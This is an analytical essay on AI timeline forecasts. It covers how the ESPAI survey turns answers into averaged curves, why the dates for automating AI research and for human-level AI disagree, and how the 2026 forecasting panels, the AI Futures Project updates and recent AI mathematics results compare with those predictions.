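Some experimental evidence favours the fixed-years format. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) tested two ways of asking people about their uncertainty over a quantity. In one, people judged the chance that the quantity fell below a given value, which corresponds to fixed years. In the other, they looked for the value that matched a given probability, shown on a wheel. The fixed-value method had a "slight but consistent" advantage in accuracy and precision, and most participants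 preferred it.

This is a reason to lean towards the later dates, but not a strong one, because the advantage was slight and ESPAI respondents typed in numbers without a wheel. An experiment of this kind also can't show which format works better for events that may be fifty years away.

The 2016 forecasts are old enough to check against events, at least for the easier tasks. Levermore (2023) did this and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Levermore used the dates given for 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities, so the score doesn't show whether the fixed-years answers would have done better.

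In 2016, the fixed-years group put "AI researcher" much further behind HLMI than the other group did. This made the fixed-years forecasts less coherent, even though that format did slightly better in the experiment.

### From three answers to one curve

The published dates come from a procedure that has stayed almost the same in all three rounds:

1. Take a respondent's three answers as three points, each with a number of years tᵢ and a probability pᵢ.
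2. Find the gamma curve F that comes closest to them, meaning the one with the smallest total of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))² over the three points.
3. For each future year, average the probabilities from all n respondents' curves, giving everyone equal weight: F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
4. Read off the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The 2017 paper calls the result a "median", which has caused some confusion. Grace warned readers that the word refers to the 50% point of the averaged curve, not the middle respondent's answer.

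The two can differ greatly. Suppose Ruth's curve for HLMI reaches 50% after 25 years, Leo expects HLMI early, and Nadia expects it very late. Leo's and Nadia's curves have the same formula as Ruth's, but with 15 replaced by 6 for Leo and 300 for Nadia.

| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Ruth | 8 | 25 | 58 |
| Nadia | 160 | 503 | 1,167 |
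| Median of the three | 8 | 25 | 58 |
| Average of the three curves | 6 | 28 | 732 |

After 28 years, Leo's curve is at 95%, Ruth's at 56% and Nadia's at less than 1%, which averages to 50%. The median and the average are close at 50%. At 90% they are centuries apart, because the average can't reach 90% until Nadia's curve reaches 70%. At 10% the average is slightly earlier than the median, because Leo's curve rises early.

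A change in one answer can also shift the average without shifting the median. If Leo's even-chance date were 20 years instead of 10, the median would stay at 25 years but the average would rise from 28 to 36.

Very late answers affect the average mainly through how many there are. If a share s of respondents effectively answers "never", the others must reach an average probability of 0.5/(1 − s) before the combined curve gets to 50%. That is 75% if a third of people answer "never", and 83% if two-fifths do. If more than half do, the curve never gets there. Whether Nadia's date is 500 years away or 5 million hardly matters. Grace and colleagues found that the size of the number they substituted for "never" in 2023 made no real difference. (In 2022 they had used the latest date anyone else gave.)

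Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would make an enormous difference. The mean of the 2023 answers for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70. With roughly 390 people answering in that format, three answers of "never" are enough to produce such a mean.

### The 2016 gap under each method

For 2016, the gap between HLMI and "AI researcher" comes out as follows, in years from the survey:

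| Method | HLMI | AI researcher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw medians, fixed probabilities, 10% point | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Raw medians, fixed probabilities, 50% point | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Raw medians, fixed probabilities, 90% point | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Raw medians, fixed years, 10% point | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Gamma curves fitted to the fixed-years medians, 50% point | About 60 | About 120 | About 60 |
| Averaged curves, both formats, 50% point | 45 | 80 to 124 | 35 to 79 |

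The fourth row needs no curve-fitting, because the fixed-years medians for both events include 10%. At that probability, the gap is three times as large as in the other format.

The 50% point in the fixed-years format is much less certain, because the median answers go no higher than 30% for HLMI and 10% for "AI researcher". The dates in the table are for hypothetical respondents who gave exactly the median answers. Most of the distance to 50% depends on the shape of the gamma curve, so a different curve would change the gap. A common alternative is the lognormal curve, which has a longer tail. Drawn through the last two answers to each question, it reaches 50% after about 65 years for HLMI and 154 for "AI researcher", a gap of almost 90 years.

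The last row has a range because the 2017 paper gives the averaged date for "AI researcher" only by region. A combined forecast can't reach 50% before the earliest group's forecast does or after the latest group's does. The overall date should therefore lie between 80 years (Europe) and 124 years (North America), unless the few respondents from elsewhere had very different views.

Moving from raw medians to averaged curves changes the HLMI date by only five years but the "AI researcher" date by at least thirty. The table suggests that the answer format, rather than the averaging, could account for most of this difference. The fixed-years medians already put the two events decades apart, and the averaged curves include the respondents who were given fixed years, while the ten-year gap leaves them out. Separating the two causes would require averaging the curves from each format on its own.

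A fair comparison uses the same survey round, answer format, probability and method of combining answers for both events, as each row of the table does. Mixing rows can shrink the gap or reverse it. Comparing the raw median for "AI researcher" (50 years) with the published date for HLMI (45 years) gives a gap of only five years. Comparing "AI researcher" from the fixed-probabilities format (50 years) with HLMI from the fixed-years format (about 60 years) puts the automation of AI research first, as the definitions require. That agreement would be meaningless, because it comes from giving the two groups different answer formats.

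Comparisons between surveys need the same care. Walsh's AI experts gave a median of 2061, the same year as ESPAI's averaged forecast, but the 2017 paper compares Walsh's result with its own raw median, reported as 2057. The raw median is the better match because Walsh's survey used one format and reported medians, although the two years are close.

Averages and medians both preserve the order of coherent answers, so the choice of method only changes the size of a conflict already in the answers. But in the fixed-probabilities format, the 2016 conflict over "AI researcher" is small enough that its size depends mostly on the method.

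### How firm the gap with FAOL is

The gap between HLMI and FAOL depends much less on the format. Adamczewski gives these raw answers from the fixed-years format in 2023:

| Years ahead | HLMI, median | HLMI, middle 70% of answers | FAOL, median | FAOL, middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% to 50% | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| 20 | 30% | 4% to 75% | 2% | 0% to 30% |
| 40 for HLMI, 50 for FAOL | 50% | 10% to 95% | 10% | 0% to 60% |

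At the 10% point, FAOL comes 40 years after HLMI in this format and 35 years after it in the other. If we mix the formats to make the gap between the medians as small as possible, taking the later HLMI date (40 years) and the earlier FAOL date (70 years), FAOL still comes 30 years later.

The averaging method matters more. Adamczewski recalculated the standard averaged curves and read them at three points instead of one. (The recalculated even-chance date for FAOL is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

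| Chance | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 63 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

The gap of seven centuries arises because about a fifth of the respondents' curves for FAOL stay so low that the average does not reach 80% until 2843. The gap is never more than 50 years in the raw medians from the fixed-probabilities format.

Respondents' probabilities for FAOL by 2080 are split between very low and very high, which makes them especially hard to summarise. (For 2040 and 2060, most respondents' curves still give very low probabilities.) An average of about 50% in 2110 is not a typical opinion, since many respondents are nearly certain that FAOL will have arrived by then and many others are nearly certain that it won't have. With answers this divided, the median can jump from one group to the other when a few people change their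 minds.

### Adamczewski's alternative curve

Adamczewski changed the standard analysis in several ways, and was much more confident about some of them than others.

One change replaces the gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers and so can pass through two points exactly but usually misses the third. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve matched two answers and missed the third badly. In the fixed-probabilities format, the missed answer was always the 10% or 90% one. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777.

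The cause is the squared error in step 2. It treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the curve, although going from 50% to 55% is a small change of opinion and going from 94% to 99% is a large one. Adamczewski recommends a different penalty, the log loss, which for each point is

−[p · log(F) + (1 − p) · log(1 − F)],

where p is the respondent's probability and F is the curve's. This grows very quickly when the curve claims near-certainty and the respondent didn't. Adamczewski also tried curves flexible enough to pass through all three points.

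None of this changed the combined forecasts much. Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough. Another probable reason is that the worst errors didn't affect the 50% answers. So the gamma curve doesn't explain why the FAOL forecast is late. The choice of curve could matter more for "AI researcher" in the fixed-years format, where many answers stay far below 50%.

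Switching from the average to the median has a large effect, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that it's an improvement. The median's main attraction is convenience, because an analyst gets the same result by taking the median of the probabilities for each year or the median of the years for each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't found a proof. For an odd number of steadily rising curves, it follows from counting, because most curves have reached 50% by 2060, for example, exactly when most respondents' 50% dates are 2060 or earlier.

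For HLMI, FAOL and all four named jobs, including "AI researcher", the median curve starts below the average and later rises above it. The median therefore gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, as in the example with Leo and Nadia. Adamczewski plots the "AI researcher" curves without printing the dates, so there is no published number for how much using the median would change the 2023 gap between "AI researcher" and HLMI.

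Another candidate was the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very small probabilities. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% only lowers it to 5.05%. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method for the main result, because many curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a single one determines the average. Capping the extreme values avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the cap.

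For HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary average gave roughly the same result as the capped geometric mean of odds, which raises every probability below about 10% to that level and lowers every probability above about 90% to that level. The ordinary average therefore ignores much of the difference between very low probabilities, or between very high ones. A method that treats the 2016 medians for 20 years ahead (10%, 1% and 0.01%) as all roughly 10% would hide the largest conflicts in the raw answers, so the raw medians are worth looking at even if the averaged curves make better forecasts.

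### Pooling two contradictory answers

Adamczewski's most visible change is to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. The resulting curve gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

The 80% date is earlier than the standard analysis's 80% date for HLMI (2110), even though half the weight now goes to people who were asked about FAOL and gave later dates. Switching to medians moves the date earlier by more than adding these people moves it later. Respondents still disagree widely, with the middle half of the pooled curves giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

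One reason to pool HLMI and FAOL is that most readers will remember only one date, and publishing two lets them pick the one they like. Adamczewski also points out that the survey's organisers already average over the two answer formats, which give contradictory answers to the same question. It seems inconsistent to do that but keep HLMI and FAOL apart because their dates disagree.

If HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, and nobody knows which wording gets better answers, pooling the forecasts is a reasonable compromise. But pooling across wordings is not quite like pooling across answer formats. Both formats ask about an event with one definition, whereas respondents may have read "every task" and "all occupations" as different things. If they did, the pooled date mixes forecasts of two events and isn't a forecast of either.

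Pooling can't establish the order in which the events will happen. It gives HLMI and FAOL the same curve, which removes the gap between them by assumption, and the position of "AI researcher" relative to that curve depends on the weights. The 2016 medians were 40 years for HLMI, 90 for FAOL and 50 for "AI researcher". A weighted average of the HLMI and FAOL medians is a crude stand-in for pooling. With equal weights, full automation is 65 years away and AI research is automated 15 years before it. If FAOL gets a weight of only 10%, full automation is 45 years away and AI research is automated five years after it. The two dates coincide when FAOL has a weight of 20%.

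The survey provides no basis for choosing the weight. Equal weighting is a natural choice for someone who wants a single date, but it would be circular to use the resulting order as evidence that researchers expect AI research to be automated first. The pooled curve also includes people who were not asked the AI researcher question, so the comparison is between different sets of respondents.

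## Forecasts that ask directly about automated AI research

We need a person's dates for both automated AI research and general human-level AI to know which they expect first. ESPAI put its HLMI and "AI researcher" questions to different people. Since 2024, several groups have treated automated AI research as a separate milestone, but few of their forecasters have also given a date for human-level AI.

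### Interviews with AI researchers

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports what eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities expected over the following five years. Two thought AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help. The other four expected AI assistants to improve but to fully automate few tasks.

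They disagreed mainly about when engineering would be automated. Coding and debugging take up much of a project, while coming up with hypotheses is vital but fairly quick. Owen also showed them sample test tasks, such as fixing a bug in a machine learning codebase. Six said that AI able to pass such tests would automate a substantial share of researchers' hours, but six doubted that AI would pass them soon.

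These answers don't give a date for automating the whole job. Someone who automates 60% of their working hours still has to do the other 40%, so even an optimist about engineering could expect the automation of "AI researcher" to be decades away.

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Leibowich and others interviewed five researchers about what would hold back progress if AI research and development (R&D) were already fully automated. The interviews leave open when that might happen.

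Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the largest interview study. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. One company researcher thought a model that good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D".

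Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs.

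All but two participants were comfortable talking about an "intelligence explosion" as if it would naturally follow once AI research was automated. That order puts automated AI research before machines that outperform people at everything. But the interviewers had supplied much of the order by defining an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which then develops still more advanced AI. Participants also didn't describe human-level AI as a separate step, so none of them had to place it before or after automated research.

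The interviewers' definition of automated research was also loose. It covered any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, so a good coding assistant might qualify without replacing any human researchers.

### Forecasting panels

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon become three times as fast, fitting the progress of 2018 to 2024 into two years. This appears to be the study that METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published that August. The median estimate was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, presumably among the superforecasters,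 since the AI experts had started at 20%.

If so, the two figures limit how likely the superforecasters could have thought such AI was. Let A be the event that AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects, and S the speed-up. Then

P(S) ≥ P(S given A) × P(A),

so 8% ≥ 18% × P(A), and P(A) can be at most about 44%. (This treats the medians as one person's beliefs and assumes that both events refer to the same period.) Even with AI that good at research, they thought a threefold speed-up was unlikely. The study is useful for judging what automated research would lead to, but the forecasters didn't date human-level AI.

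The Forecasting Research Institute has run a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. Its members include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters. One question presents three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels. Because the scenario combines these abilities, a forecast for it can't show which one the forecaster expects first.

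### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no slower scenario to choose. Seeing so much progress described as "slow" could also have made others expect more progress.

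Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that respondents chose the "best matching" scenario, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could still choose it. Murphy added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, but Bouchard considered it close to artificial general intelligence, if not already there. People evidently read the same description very differently, as ESPAI respondents may have done with "every task".

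Another problem was that the institute at first presented the experts' average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The question had instead asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose that 80% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario if it really happened, and that 15% would choose it even if it didn't. (Both numbers are invented.) If p is the chance that it happens, the expected share of votes is

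0.80p + 0.15(1 − p).

This equals 23% when p is about 12%, roughly half the figure the institute published. The two numbers match only if panellists will agree completely about which scenario occurred, or if their errors cancel out.

Murphy at first defended the use of probabilities, but by December 2025 the institute had rewritten the result as a predicted share of panellists. Bouchard was right about that error. It's harder to tell whether the ambitious slow scenario also distorted the answers, because testing this would require giving some respondents a version with a lower starting point.

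### The 2026 study of economists and AI company staff

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used three similar scenarios but asked respondents how likely each one was. They surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

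The rapid scenario combines autonomous AI researchers that shorten years of work to months or days with AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Research, programming and robotics improve together in all three scenarios, so someone who expected automated AI researchers in 2028 but clumsy robots until 2040 would have to choose the closest scenario. This study therefore also can't settle whether AI research will be automated before AI reaches human level.

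It does show what economists expect from such progress. If the rapid scenario happened, they expected annual economic growth of 3.5% and 55% of adults still in the labour force by 2050, down from 62% today. They therefore expected people to keep working long after machines can do most of their tasks. That's compatible with early automation of AI research, because the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely employers use it.

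### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, dates automated AI research and broadly superhuman AI separately. Its main milestones are:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
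- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) connects coding automation to superintelligence in one calculation. In the model, as AI takes over more AI research, progress speeds up and later milestones arrive sooner.

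Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple formula for the first step. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals until u is high enough for an Automated Coder. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂[(u needed − 1) / (u now − 1)].

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would require making them 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028.

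The forecast date depends heavily on today's speed-up, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic staff had reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, a speed-up of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030 and a speed-up of 4 moves it to September 2027. Lifland and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the speed-up.

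Daniel Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland combined this approach with others to make their overall forecasts of when an Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive until October 2070 or later.

### The November 2026 update

Three months later, the group's timelines were much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

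Their main new evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the update, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in Kokotajlo's model.

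METR concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training couldn't explain the change. But as 凤凰网 notes, METR removed the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check an important step in the argument.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
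| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of R&D tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

(Two dates in one row come from different assumptions.)

The dates are close together, but they confirm each other less than independent estimates would. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so an error in either could shift the dates in more than one row.

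The update is useful for judging the order in which SAR and TED-AI arrive because the same people forecast both. For example, a forecaster might give SAR an 80% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance. If TED-AI can't arrive without SAR, then in the futures where SAR arrives before 2028, this forecaster gives TED-AI a 50/80, or about 63%, chance of doing so too. That implies that SAR leads TED-AI by months in many of those futures.

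This order follows partly from the definitions, because AI research is one of the tasks that TED-AI covers. The short gap is more informative than the order, and more disputed.

### Whether automated research quickly leads to everything else

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts that AI will soon surpass experts in every field. Tadepalli considers it plausible, but not settled, that progress in other fields will require data that AI companies can't get by running more experiments on their own computers. METR studied only progress in AI at one company, so its report doesn't show how quickly automated AI research would lead to AI that is better at law or biology.

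If such a bottleneck exists, AI research is automated even further ahead of human-level AI, so this objection doesn't support the ESPAI order, in which AI research comes last.

Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Under the assumptions of one model, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, which Tadepalli calculates implies a speed-up factor of about 1.3. The speed-up compared with having no AI should be larger, though, because the OpenAI question compared the newest models with the older GPT-5.2.

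More computing power for experiments could also explain some of Anthropic's progress. A company has good reason to give more computing power to researchers who become more productive, so the two causes are hard to separate.

### Patel, Erdil and OpenAI's target

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among those who changed their forecasts that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, a gap of perhaps a year or two. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics.

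The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Neither figure is a date for automated AI research alone, so they don't show how far ahead of human-level AI Erdil expects it to come. The other 80% could include futures in which AI research is automated early but no explosion follows.

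OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI can decide for itself what counts as meeting this goal. An early target can help attract investors and staff even if the company later misses it.

Of all these sources, only the AI Futures Project and Patel gave separate forecasts for both milestones:

| Source | Automated AI research | General human-level AI |
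|---|---|---|
| Owen, 8 researchers | Outlook for five years | Not dated |
| Field and colleagues, 25 researchers | Expected path | Not a separate step |
| Pilot study, 2025 | Used as a condition | Not dated |
| LEAP | Part of a scenario for 2030 | Part of the same scenario |
| Karger and colleagues | Part of a scenario for 2030 | Part of the same scenario |
| Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |
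| Patel | Within a couple of years | By 2030 |
| Erdil | No separate date | Median of 2040 |
| OpenAI | Target of March 2028 | No paired target |

(The right-hand column covers several definitions, most of them weaker than HLMI.)

### Why these forecasts differ from ESPAI

In October 2023, ESPAI respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2047, and much has happened in AI since. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* now also presents results from the 2024 round, but even those answers came almost two years before METR's report on Anthropic. More recent evidence can explain why the AI Futures Project gives earlier dates than ESPAI respondents do, but not why it puts the milestones in a different order.

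The forecasters are also a different kind of sample. ESPAI invited thousands of people because they had published at certain venues, and its emails were vague about the topic. Field and colleagues found seven of their participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through contacts and recommendations. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 (14%) agreed. ESPAI's response rate in 2023 was similar, at 15%, but the people Field and colleagues invited were much more likely to have a view on automated research. The AI Futures Project's update has six authors, who work together and share a model.

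Their definitions also differ from ESPAI's. SAR compares AI with the world's best researchers, while the "AI researcher" question compares it with human workers in general. TED-AI is easier to reach than HLMI in one important way, because Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. AI could meet that description while people were still better at physical jobs such as plumbing. HLMI could therefore come years after TED-AI, so a forecast of TED-AI in 2027 is not a forecast of HLMI in that year.

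The most likely reason for the different order is that the AI Futures Project works out its dates together. The project has to decide how automated research affects everything that follows, so a date for TED-AI decades before SAR would stand out as a mistake. ESPAI's separate groups had no such check. A joint model makes forecasts more coherent, but its dates can still be badly wrong if automated research speeds up progress less than assumed.

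### Reasons to trust or doubt each group

People at leading AI companies know about unreleased models and can see how much of their own work AI already does. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that seeing rapid progress first-hand was a large part of why people inside the companies have different views from those outside. But employees may own shares in their company, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. Participants in the study mentioned this selection effect, and some sceptics added that companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors.

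Academics are under different pressures. One participant said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another described scepticism as part of academic culture. This caution is useful in a field with a long history of broken promises. It could also stop academics from taking early automation seriously when the evidence changes, especially if they don't see the newest systems. We therefore can't tell from the split between companies and universities which side is biased, and both could be.

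The AI Futures Project is unusually open about its methods and mistakes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Their December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than their previous model did. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and in August it moved to November 2027.

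It is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence appears, but changes this large mean that the exact dates deserve little weight. The group also campaigns on the issue. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues argue that the prospect of SAR in 2027 makes it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development. They may support a pause because they expect SAR soon, but people who want a pause also have a reason to find early dates convincing.

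Superforecasters have less at stake and good records in other subjects, but they have forecast recent AI progress poorly. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The comparison isn't neutral, because Todd is a LEAP panellist who argued in 2025 that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030, but it does include Todd's own errors.

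Todd suggests that developments company leaders predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for OpenAI's target, which was 18 months away in September 2026, an automated AI researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. But the ratio is based on short-term predictions and may not hold over a longer period. No group has a track record of forecasting the time between automated AI research and human-level AI, because neither has happened yet, and success at forecasting benchmark scores is only weak evidence that a group can forecast that gap.

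## How the predicted order compares with events so far

Forecasters can get every date wrong and still get the order right. Suppose they expect three events in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and the events happen in 2025, 2026 and 2027. The last date is off by 23 years, but anyone who used the forecast to decide what to prepare for first would have chosen correctly. Forecasters can also get the order of two events wrong while missing each date by only a year, if the events are close together.

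Whether AI research will be automated before human-level AI arrives is a question about order. AI can now do some of the ESPAI tasks, so we can check whether respondents could predict the order of milestones at all.

A simple check uses pairs of milestones. For every pair where we know which came first, see whether the forecast put that one first. If R pairs are right and W are wrong, the score is

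(R − W) / (R + W).

A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and guessing scores about 0. Milestones that haven't happened can still be used, because every milestone that has happened came before them.

### Mathematics

Grace and colleagues point out that respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing unsolved problem. Respondents expected the theorems in 2045 and the solution in 2050.

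ChatGPT seems to have made respondents more optimistic about AI writing a novel but not about it proving theorems. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for the novel-writing task shortened by about six years in the fixed-probabilities format, the largest drop for any of the 32 repeated tasks. The expected wait for the theorem-proving task didn't change.

AI then progressed in mathematics much faster than the survey respondents expected. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores for their AI systems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores. The survey's contest item is about the Putnam competition, not the Olympiad, but AI has since solved much harder problems than either contest sets, so it would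 be strange to count the Putnam item as still out of reach.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The same month, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are given as examples in the survey item.

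These were part of a much larger wave. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

Whether these results meet the survey's items depends on the wording:

- **Unsolved problem:** the machine must solve one problem from a list "without more input from humans". An AI-written proof could still have started from a person's suggestion, and "with AI" leaves room for a lot of human help. But the item requires only one success. With so many problems falling in a few months, it is very likely that at least one solution meets the condition.
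- **Publishable theorems:** the machine must prove them "routinely and autonomously", and must also come up with the theorems. "Routinely" is no longer in much doubt, since OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6, 2026. Coming up with the theorems is less clear, because a famous open problem already has a statement that a person wrote.

The theorem item still seems likely to have been met. Most papers in top journals prove something far less difficult than VP ≠ VNP, and the survey counts a task as feasible if a leading lab could get a machine to do it within a year. A lab whose models can settle famous problems could probably also get them to propose new statements worth proving. However, it would also be reasonable to wait until a model has done this before counting the item as met.

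It is harder to judge whether AI can write the novel. The novel has to be "good enough" for the *New York Times* best-seller list but doesn't have to appear there, and real sales depend on the author's name and the publisher's marketing as well as the writing. Still, even if AI became able to write such a novel the day after the survey closed in October 2023, that was only about three years before the mathematics. The respondents may have had the order right, but the 20-year gap they expected was far too long.

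### Laundry and house wiring

The opposite has happened with the physical tasks. The laundry item requires a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. The wiring item requires it to install the wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence instruction and the information an electrician would get.

Respondents in 2023 expected AI to manage both tasks before it could prove publishable theorems. The 2016 respondents were even more confident about laundry. Their median forecast was an even chance that AI could do the laundry task within 5.5 years, or by early 2022, compared with 50 years for the theorems. Levermore judged that robots still couldn't do the laundry task in February 2023.

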